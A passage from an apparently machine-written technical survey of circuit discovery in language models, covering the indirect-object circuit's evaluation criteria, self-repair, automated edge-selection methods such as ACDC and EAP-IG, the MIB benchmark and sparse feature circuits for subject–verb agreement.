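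If the model detects repeated names, as the explanation claims, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

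### Three criteria

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues mean-ablate all other heads, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three different names. Averages over the original sentences would still contain the information that one name occurs twice, because this is true of all of them.

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference. $M\setminus K$ is the model with a set of heads $K$ knocked out, and $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads. Faithfulness requires a small value of

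$$|F(M)-F(C)|.$$

The reported gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. However, an appendix to the same preprint gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, which would be 74%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) also found that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

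Besides the 26 heads, the circuit's score also relies on the MLP layers (the layers of neurons that follow each attention layer), all of which Wang and colleagues left intact. When they knocked out every MLP layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The circuit therefore identifies which attention heads move the information, but not what the MLPs contribute.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay close when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of $C$, this value should be small:

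$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|.$$

A circuit that includes only one input of an OR gate can be faithful but fails the completeness test. If $K$ is that input, removing $K$ leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still performs the task through the gate's other input.

Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which this value is large:

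$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|.$$

### Why minimality allows other knockouts

The backup name movers are the reason for including $K$. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the score of the right name. The negative name movers also lowered it less, and one began to raise it.

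Removing a backup head from the intact circuit would have little effect, since the name movers still work. But if $K$ contains the name movers, the backup head's contribution becomes visible. In the preprint's appendix, removing the three name movers lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.11. Then removing six of the backup heads, one at a time, lowers it to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and finally 0.81.

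With a suitable $K$ for each, removing any of the 26 heads changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original 3.56. The largest change was 1.30, for a duplicate-token head, and the smallest was 0.04, for two of the backup heads. The test is lenient because each head has more than 33 million possible sets $K$, and only one has to produce a noticeable change. The change can also be in either direction. For example, removing the third name mover after the other two raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

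Completeness is much harder to establish because the gap must be small for all 67 million subsets of the circuit. Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, produced only small gaps. But a greedy search that built $K$ one head at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit failed the completeness test. One set it found contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and such mixtures of roles make it hard to tell what the circuit is missing.

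A simpler 13-head circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so choosing by faithfulness and size would have favoured it over the larger circuit. Random and class knockouts easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

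They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one layer at a time. For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score, with all other layers held constant. The total effect is the change in the score when later layers can respond to the ablation. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also disrupt the later layers that depend on it. In the middle layers, where later layers compensated most, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

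Part of this compensation is the Hydra effect, in which a later attention layer takes over part of what the ablated component did. Another part comes from erasure, where a later layer cancels some of what an earlier one wrote. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has replaced the head. McGrath and colleagues found that attention layers' response mattered more early in the network. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers subtracting less.

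*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) partly explains the backup behaviour in the name task. Some attention heads normally suppress the prediction of certain other heads, and they suppress it less when those other heads are ablated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for individual heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define it as

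$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but no single percentage describes it. It varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes the score of the correct token rose after the ablation.

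Some of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores. It divides the stream by a number $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The new divisor $S'$ is then smaller, so everything that remains counts for more. When no other component responds, the change in the score is

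$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

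A few neurons can also do much of the compensating when a head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one ablated head offset 10% of its direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating for a certain head on more than 16% of the tokens. Researchers therefore can't simply add a fixed list of backup neurons to a circuit.

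Erasure also seems to be common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to partly cancel the previous layer's output, even without ablation. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2. A layer's correction grew or shrank with the previous layer's output, so ablating one layer should weaken the next layer's correction. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads in the name task.

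### What single ablations miss

Because of self-repair, single ablations can rank components in the wrong order. Suppose the first of two heads has a direct effect of 1.0 and the second has a direct effect of 0.4. When each is ablated, later components restore 80% of the first head's effect and 10% of the second's, so the heads get relevance scores of 0.20 and 0.36. The second head ranks higher even though it contributes less in the intact model, and a threshold of 0.3 would exclude the first.

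McGrath and colleagues warn against ranking components for removal in this way, because the scores don't fully reflect how the intact network works. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery, which only requires deciding which components to include. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate often won't change the decision. They expect errors mainly in borderline cases, or on narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. The name task is arguably one of those tasks, because the model lost only 5% of its score without its three name movers.

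Measuring direct effects avoids the problem of compensation but misses components that work through others. The S-inhibition heads, for example, influence the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend. Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching, holding the LayerNorm scale constant during an ablation, and avoiding zero ablation, which changes that scale the most. Knocking out several heads together, as in Wang and colleagues' minimality test, can reveal backups, but researchers need to choose the right group.

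Backup heads also differ from circuits that can each perform the task alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that such circuits exist in the model's normal operation, not only after an ablation.

### From criteria to hypothesis tests

The three criteria don't define how small or large a difference must be. To provide reference points, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Their circuits are sets of edges rather than heads. Each test has a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit, and a circuit passes if the data don't reject it at the 5% level:

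- **Equivalence:** on a random input $x$, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to have the higher task score $s$, within 10 percentage points:
$$\left|P\big(s(C(x))>s(M(x))\big)-\tfrac12\right|<0.1.$$
- **Independence:** after one knocks out the circuit, the score of the remaining network is statistically independent of the full model's score. Any dependence suggests that the circuit has left out information relevant to the task.
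- **Minimality:** removing an edge $e$ from the circuit changes the score by more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time:
$$P(\delta_e>\delta_{\text{random}})>0.9.$$
Here $\delta$ is the average absolute change in the score. To estimate $\delta_{\text{random}}$, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges. They correct for the number of edges they test, and the circuit fails if the data reject the hypothesis for any of them.

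They tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles simple programs into transformers, so the true circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. GPT-2 small contains the indirect-object circuit and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Smaller models contain the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation.

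| Circuit | Scores higher than the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | identical scores | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% of inputs | fail | pass | pass |
| Names | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear. The main results list it as a pass, but according to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from irrelevant ones.

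The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit whose score is 0.01 too low on every input fails, while one whose score is far too high on half of the inputs and far too low on the other half passes. A circuit can also pass because there were too few data to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

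Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the name circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Their minimality test removes each edge from an otherwise intact circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues only require a head to matter after some set $K$ of other heads has been knocked out. Shi and colleagues' test would therefore probably classify many edges of the backup heads as unnecessary, because the name movers are still working. This is how the name circuit can pass one minimality test and fail the other.

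Shi and colleagues also used easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the network. These circuits are therefore not arbitrary, even though they fail most of the strict tests.

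Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. For the name and greater-than circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with those from another prompt moved the score further from the model's original score than replacing the whole network's activations did. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

A high faithfulness score for a set of heads is little evidence that any particular set of edges between them is sufficient. Wang and colleagues chose heads and kept the edges between them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such extra edges contribute, using circuits that an algorithm had selected edge by edge for a copying task. Keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

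## Automated edge selection, from ACDC to a shared benchmark

Wang and colleagues selected whole attention heads for the name task. Selecting individual edges gives a more precise circuit, but a model has far too many edges to examine by hand.

### The graph of edges

Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so each one is connected to all the later ones. A head reads the stream through three separate inputs. Its query and key determine where it attends, and its value determines what it copies. In GPT-2 small, each input of a head in the last layer can read from 144 sources (the token input, 132 earlier heads and 11 MLP layers), which makes 432 edges into a single head. The whole graph has about 32,000 edges.

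Ablating an edge changes only what one component receives from another. If head A feeds both B and C, ablating the edge from A to B means that B receives A's output from a corrupted prompt, while C still receives A's original output.

### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tests the incoming edges in turn. If $G$ is the model, $H$ the current circuit and $H'$ the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

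$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H')-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the model's, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.30. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.33, ACDC removes the edge because the increase is less than $\tau$, and the next test starts from 0.33. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence but not the total increase, since a thousand removals that each add 0.001 would raise it by 1.

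Each test takes one run of the model. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, its incoming edges no longer matter, so those edges don't need testing, which saves many runs. A full search on the name task took eight minutes on one GPU with each head's three inputs merged, but searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took hours.

ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than task, where it selected 68 of the 32,000 edges using the difference in probability between right and wrong years instead of the KL divergence. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. That circuit has 262 edges in the version used for comparison, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of it. This isn't necessarily a fault, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges with little effect.

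On the name task, ACDC found nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but none of the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges, including some from the negative heads, but it also included heads that the earlier work hadn't identified. When ACDC used the logit difference instead, it missed the negative heads at every threshold, because removing a head that lowers the right name's score raises the logit difference.

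### Estimating every edge from gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with attribution scores for edges. If an edge carries the vector $e$ on the clean prompt and $e'$ on the corrupted one, its score is

$$\left|(e'-e)^{\top}\frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\right|.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then keeps the $k$ edges with the highest scores. It can't use the KL divergence for $M$, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing is ablated, so every gradient there is zero.

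EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues found this surprising because EAP only approximates the ablations that ACDC carries out. On the docstring task, EAP's estimates accounted for just 27% of the variation in the true ablation effects. But ranking edges doesn't require accurate estimates, as long as the circuit's edges tend to score higher than the rest. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as they claim.

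The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean run:

$$\left|(e'-e)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\bigg|_{k/Z}\right|.$$

This helps with the OR gate $M=\min(1,a+b)$, whose gradients are zero on the clean run. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input scores about 0.5.

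One variant, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the token embeddings along the path and needs about $Z$ passes. The other, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations one layer at a time and needs about $Z$ passes per layer. With the usual $Z=5$, the first needs about 5 passes on GPT-2 small and the second about 60, because the model has 12 layers.

### Learning a mask over all edges

A third approach treats the whole selection as one optimisation problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, by Chen and colleagues, describes two methods of this kind. Edge Pruning (2024) gives each edge a mask value and trains all the mask values together. Turning an edge's mask off replaces the edge's real value with its value on a corrupted prompt or with an average. The training loss penalises both differences from the full model's output and the number of edges kept.

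DiscoGP (2025) sets pruned edges to zero. Its developers' objection to the usual replacement is that values from a corrupted prompt still contain much of the original information, such as the structure of the sentence, so a circuit may depend on them. DiscoGP also requires the complement, meaning all the edges outside the circuit, to fail at the task. Each edge $e$ has a learnable number $l_e$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a probability of keeping the edge. The loss is

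$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}+\lambda_s\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\sigma(l_e)+\lambda_c\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}},$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges. At each training step, the method samples which edges are on, runs the masked model and adjusts the probabilities. In one example from Chen and colleagues, 3.6% of GPT-2's edges were enough to prefer the right name on every prompt. The other 96.4% preferred it on 46% of prompts, about what guessing between two names would give.

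### What happens to interchangeable edges

Suppose two edges do nearly the same job. The model shows 100% of the behaviour with both edges, 80% with either one alone, and 0% with neither. Ablating either edge alone lowers the behaviour by 20 percentage points, so each has an individual score of 0.2. Because the scores are equal, no threshold on them can keep exactly one edge. A threshold below 0.2 keeps both, although the second adds little, and a threshold above 0.2 removes both and destroys the behaviour.

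ACDC can keep one of the two edges because it tests the second after removing the first. With a threshold of 0.3, it removes the first edge, which worsens the metric by 0.2, but keeps the second because removing it would worsen the metric by another 0.8. With a threshold of 0.1, it keeps both.

Mask learning compares whole sets of edges. If the penalty per edge is $\lambda$, the total loss is $2\lambda$ with both edges, $0.2+\lambda$ with one, and 1 with neither, so keeping one edge is the best choice for any $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.8. DiscoGP also penalises behaviour that remains in the complement. If the circuit has only one of the edges, the complement has the other and still shows 80% of the behaviour. Adding 0.8 to the loss for this makes keeping both edges the best choice for any $\lambda$ below 1. The extra term therefore favours a complete circuit over the smallest one that works.

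Sampling each edge as on or off also prevents the mask from settling on two half-kept edges. For an exact OR gate, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of keeping each input. The average loss is $(1-p)(1-q)+\lambda(p+q)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, keeping each input with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.19, while always keeping one and never the other gives 0.10. The two inputs are equally good, so the starting values and random noise determine which one remains.

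*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* tests methods on a tiny transformer with an OR gate fed by two attention heads. ACDC kept one head, and a gradient-based score kept neither. Subnetwork Probing, an earlier mask-learning method, kept one head plus several components that the gate doesn't use.

Integrated gradients would keep both inputs of that gate, but their scores shrink as the number of alternatives grows. If any one of ten edges is enough, each gradient is nonzero for only the first tenth of the path, and each edge scores about 0.1. An unrelated edge with a score of 0.15 would rank above all ten, even though at least one of them is necessary.

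### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of these methods first appeared with their own tests, so their results were hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four tasks: the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about object colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and each method runs only on some combinations of model and task. A fifth, specially trained model contains a known circuit for the name task.

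For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, with $m$ the logit difference and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge ablated, faithfulness is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Comparing methods at one circuit size could favour whichever method suits that size. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and compute two areas:

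$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the model, and 0 is perfect. A method whose circuits have one and a half times the model's logit difference at every size would get a CPR of 1.5, better than a perfect copy's 1, but a CMD of 0.5.

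The table shows CMD for the three combinations on which all the listed methods ran. The last column is the AUROC on the known circuit, roughly the chance that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
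| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average by both measures. Its lead is clear for CPR but depends on one result for CMD. Over all 11 combinations, EAP-IG-inputs has an average CMD of 0.068 and plain EAP 0.075, but plain EAP is slightly ahead if the name task on Qwen is excluded. Attribution for whole components does badly partly because the benchmark counts every outgoing edge of a selected component towards the circuit's size.

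Ablating each edge individually did worse than estimating the effect of doing so on two of the three combinations, and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. They also note that the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating thousands together, which running a circuit requires. But UGS, which learns a mask over many edges at once, wasn't the best method either, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. The comparison didn't include ACDC, Edge Pruning or DiscoGP.

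CMD is also a weak test of small circuits, because circuits with less than 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the area. Suppose a method's circuits do nothing until they have 5% of the edges, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small, and match the model perfectly from 10%. The method would have a CMD of about 0.07, as good as plain EAP's average, but would be useless to anyone looking for a circuit of a few hundred edges.

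Later in 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues) compared new entries on private test data. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both EAP-IG variants and a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the name task, this raised CPR from EAP-IG-inputs' 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2, and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen.

Another team recomputed the scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. It reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive effects and chose the final set by integer programming instead of greedily. This method had some of the lowest CMD values, such as 0.01 for names in Qwen, but it had 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where EAP-IG-inputs had 0.14. Arad and colleagues suggest that discarding unstable edges makes circuits behave more like the whole model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in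 the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a further improvement from RelP, an attribution method that changes how gradients pass through the network. On Llama, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two.

### How much the scores depend on the test

The ACDC paper ran the method with different metrics and ablations and measured how well it recovered known circuits. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) across thresholds, where 1 is perfect and random selection scores about 0.5.

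| Task | Resampling, KL | Resampling, task score | Zeros, KL | Zeros, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Names | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Tracr, proportions | – | 0.68 | – | 1.00 |
| Tracr, reversing lists | – | 0.20 | – | 1.00 |

No setting is best on every task. Zero ablation is perfect for the two compiled Tracr programs but poor for the names task. The 68-edge greater-than circuit came from resampling with the task score. That setting has an AUC of only 0.46 on greater-than, so a good result at one threshold is weak evidence about the setting as a whole. These AUCs are calculated on the assumption that the hand-made circuits are correct, which is doubtful for the trained models.

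The task score can also reward circuits for outperforming the model. In the ACDC experiments, some circuits for the name task reached logit differences above 15, while the full model's was about 4. CPR can reward such circuits too, and EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 on the name task in Gemma. CMD penalises them, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for also penalising methods that correctly identify strong negative components. These methods include the negative components in their small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD.

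The choice of ablation can also decide a comparison between methods. On the name task in GPT-2, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it computes its scores with values from a corrupted prompt and 0.29 when it uses average values. Mueller and colleagues expected the first version to do better because the benchmark itself uses corrupted prompts to evaluate circuits. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that small changes in the ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness. Average faithfulness can also hide failures on individual inputs, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues on this problem. For example, a circuit that gets half the model's score on half of the prompts and 1.5 times the model's score on the rest has an average faithfulness of 1.

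The ACDC paper includes a control test on a small model that continues repeated sequences. Shuffling the model's weights removed this ability, and each method then searched the shuffled model for a circuit that would reproduce the original model's output. All the methods did much worse than on the intact model. But with zero ablation, Subnetwork Probing and the gradient-based score still made some progress, which suggests that they are more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

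### Learning how to prune

Each of these methods starts again for every new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train one policy that prunes circuits for many behaviours in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to 3,000 candidate edges. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

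$$\Phi=w\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)-\lambda\max(0,\tau-f),$$

where $k$ of the $K$ candidates remain, $f$ is faithfulness based on the KL divergence, and $\tau$ is now the target for faithfulness. Removing edges raises $\Phi$ until $f$ falls below the target, after which a large $\lambda$ makes further losses expensive. When the policy removes several edges, it scores the others again after each choice, so it can learn not to remove two edges that can replace each other.

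Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours (four versions each of the name, greater-than and docstring tasks) and tested it on seven others. Without further training, the policy found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges for these seven. A short extra round of training on each behaviour reduced the circuits to 290 to 700 edges, with faithfulness from 0.89 to 0.995.

The table shows the number of edges each method kept, with faithfulness in brackets, and the number of times it ran the model. ACDC and a greedy search on EAP-IG scores had a target faithfulness of at least 0.9. The last two rows show behaviours outside the training set, for which the policy had the extra training.

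| Behaviour | ACDC | Greedy EAP-IG | MechRL | ACDC runs | MechRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 11,918 | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) | 4,383 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) | 19,940 | 2,448 |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) | 9,599 | 2,551 |
| Country–capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 5,171 | 2,364 |

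ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target for eight of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. On acronyms, the greedy search found a slightly smaller one, with 100 edges against ACDC's 103. ACDC missed the target only on capitals, where MechRL also narrowly missed it. MechRL's circuits were more faithful than ACDC's for seven of the ten behaviours, so some of their extra edges may have improved faithfulness.

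The run counts exclude MechRL's training, which took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training, which took about 40,000 per new behaviour. ACDC averaged about 8,300 runs per behaviour, so MechRL with the extra training always needs more runs than ACDC. Without the extra training, MechRL would save computation only after about 100 behaviours, and its circuits would be larger. Khadka claims no overall saving and presents the result as evidence that a pruning procedure can transfer between behaviours.

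Between 30% and 50% of the edges in MechRL's circuits had individual EAP-IG scores too low to appear in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. However, the policy can't recover edges outside the 3,000 candidates. Khadka left out the induction task because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidates, half of the graph's edges.

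## Subject–verb agreement: circuits of latents against circuits of neurons

The circuits for the name and greater-than tasks consist of attention heads, MLP layers and the edges between them. Many of these components have several functions, so a circuit can show that a head matters without showing what information it passes on. SAE latents and single neurons are finer units, but a model has far more of them, and a circuit built from them could be too large to read. Subject–verb agreement has become the usual task for comparing circuits of latents with circuits of neurons.

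### Latents as nodes of a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. The final version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), added Gemma-2-2B. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural, in four structures:

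| Structure | Example opening | Right and wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are, is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like, likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have, has |

In the last two structures, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so the model can't rely on the nearest noun.

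An SAE rebuilds an activation only approximately. To use latents as parts of the model, Marks and colleagues add back whatever the SAE misses:

$$x=\sum_i a_i d_i+b+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error term, and the rest is the SAE's usual reconstruction. The equation is exact, so the model behaves as before, but researchers can change each latent and each error term separately. Marks and colleagues applied this decomposition to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. The same latent at two token positions counts as two nodes.

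They estimated each node's effect on the choice of verb with integrated gradients and kept every node whose average effect exceeded a threshold in magnitude. They selected edges with a second threshold. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all other nodes with their means (mean ablation) and measured the circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 0 matches the fully ablated model and 1 matches the intact one.

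In the latent circuits, about 100 nodes were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. When Marks and colleagues applied the same method to neurons, they needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to reproduce half of it. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Ablating a few nodes of the latent circuit eliminated the behaviour, but with neurons they had to ablate hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

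These tests leave out the first third of the network. Latents there tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from those Marks and colleagues used to find the circuit. The figures therefore don't include all the nodes that the model needs to recognise a plural noun.

The circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand also explain much less. For verbs after a relative clause, they chose a threshold that left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so each explained about a fifth of the behaviour. About 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour on average over all four structures. The 86 nodes explain less than that because some of the other structures are easier and because the 86 include early nodes that the test ignores.

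The labelled circuits suggest that some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others seem to detect where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends, and help move information about the subject's number to the last word before the verb. In Pythia, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their latents, so the model seems to process the two structures similarly.

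### What the error terms contribute

Counting nodes favours the latent circuits, because an error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, with 512 entries in Pythia. A circuit with 90 latents and 10 error terms would have 100 nodes, but the error terms would contain 5,120 numbers and the latents only 90. Nobody knows what those 5,120 numbers represent, so the circuit would be harder to understand than its node count suggests.

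Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error terms and neurons aren't comparable, and they repeated the test without the error terms. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but also removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped faithfulness, no matter how many latents the circuit included.

A direction can account for little of the variance in a model's activations and still strongly affect its output, so the SAEs' errors can matter more than their share of the variance suggests. In the 2024 version, Pythia's residual-stream SAEs explained 85% to 96% of the variance, depending on the layer, but replacing the residual stream at a single layer with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58.

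Keeping the error terms makes this gap visible. A circuit that omits them may be unfaithful because the selection was poor or because the dictionary lacks something the model uses. When error terms are among the candidates, a high score for one of them suggests that the dictionary is missing something. Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms accounted for a smaller share of the effect in circuits from SAEs that seemed better, and suggest using this share as a measure of SAE quality.

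### A different kind of neuron

The result for neurons depends on what counts as one. Marks and colleagues use the word for any single entry of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. But an MLP layer also has hidden neurons. It first computes a longer list of activations, using a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and then combines them into the layer's output. If hidden neuron $v$ has activation $h_v$ and output weights $w_v$, the output is, apart from any constant,

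$$m=\sum_v h_v w_v.$$

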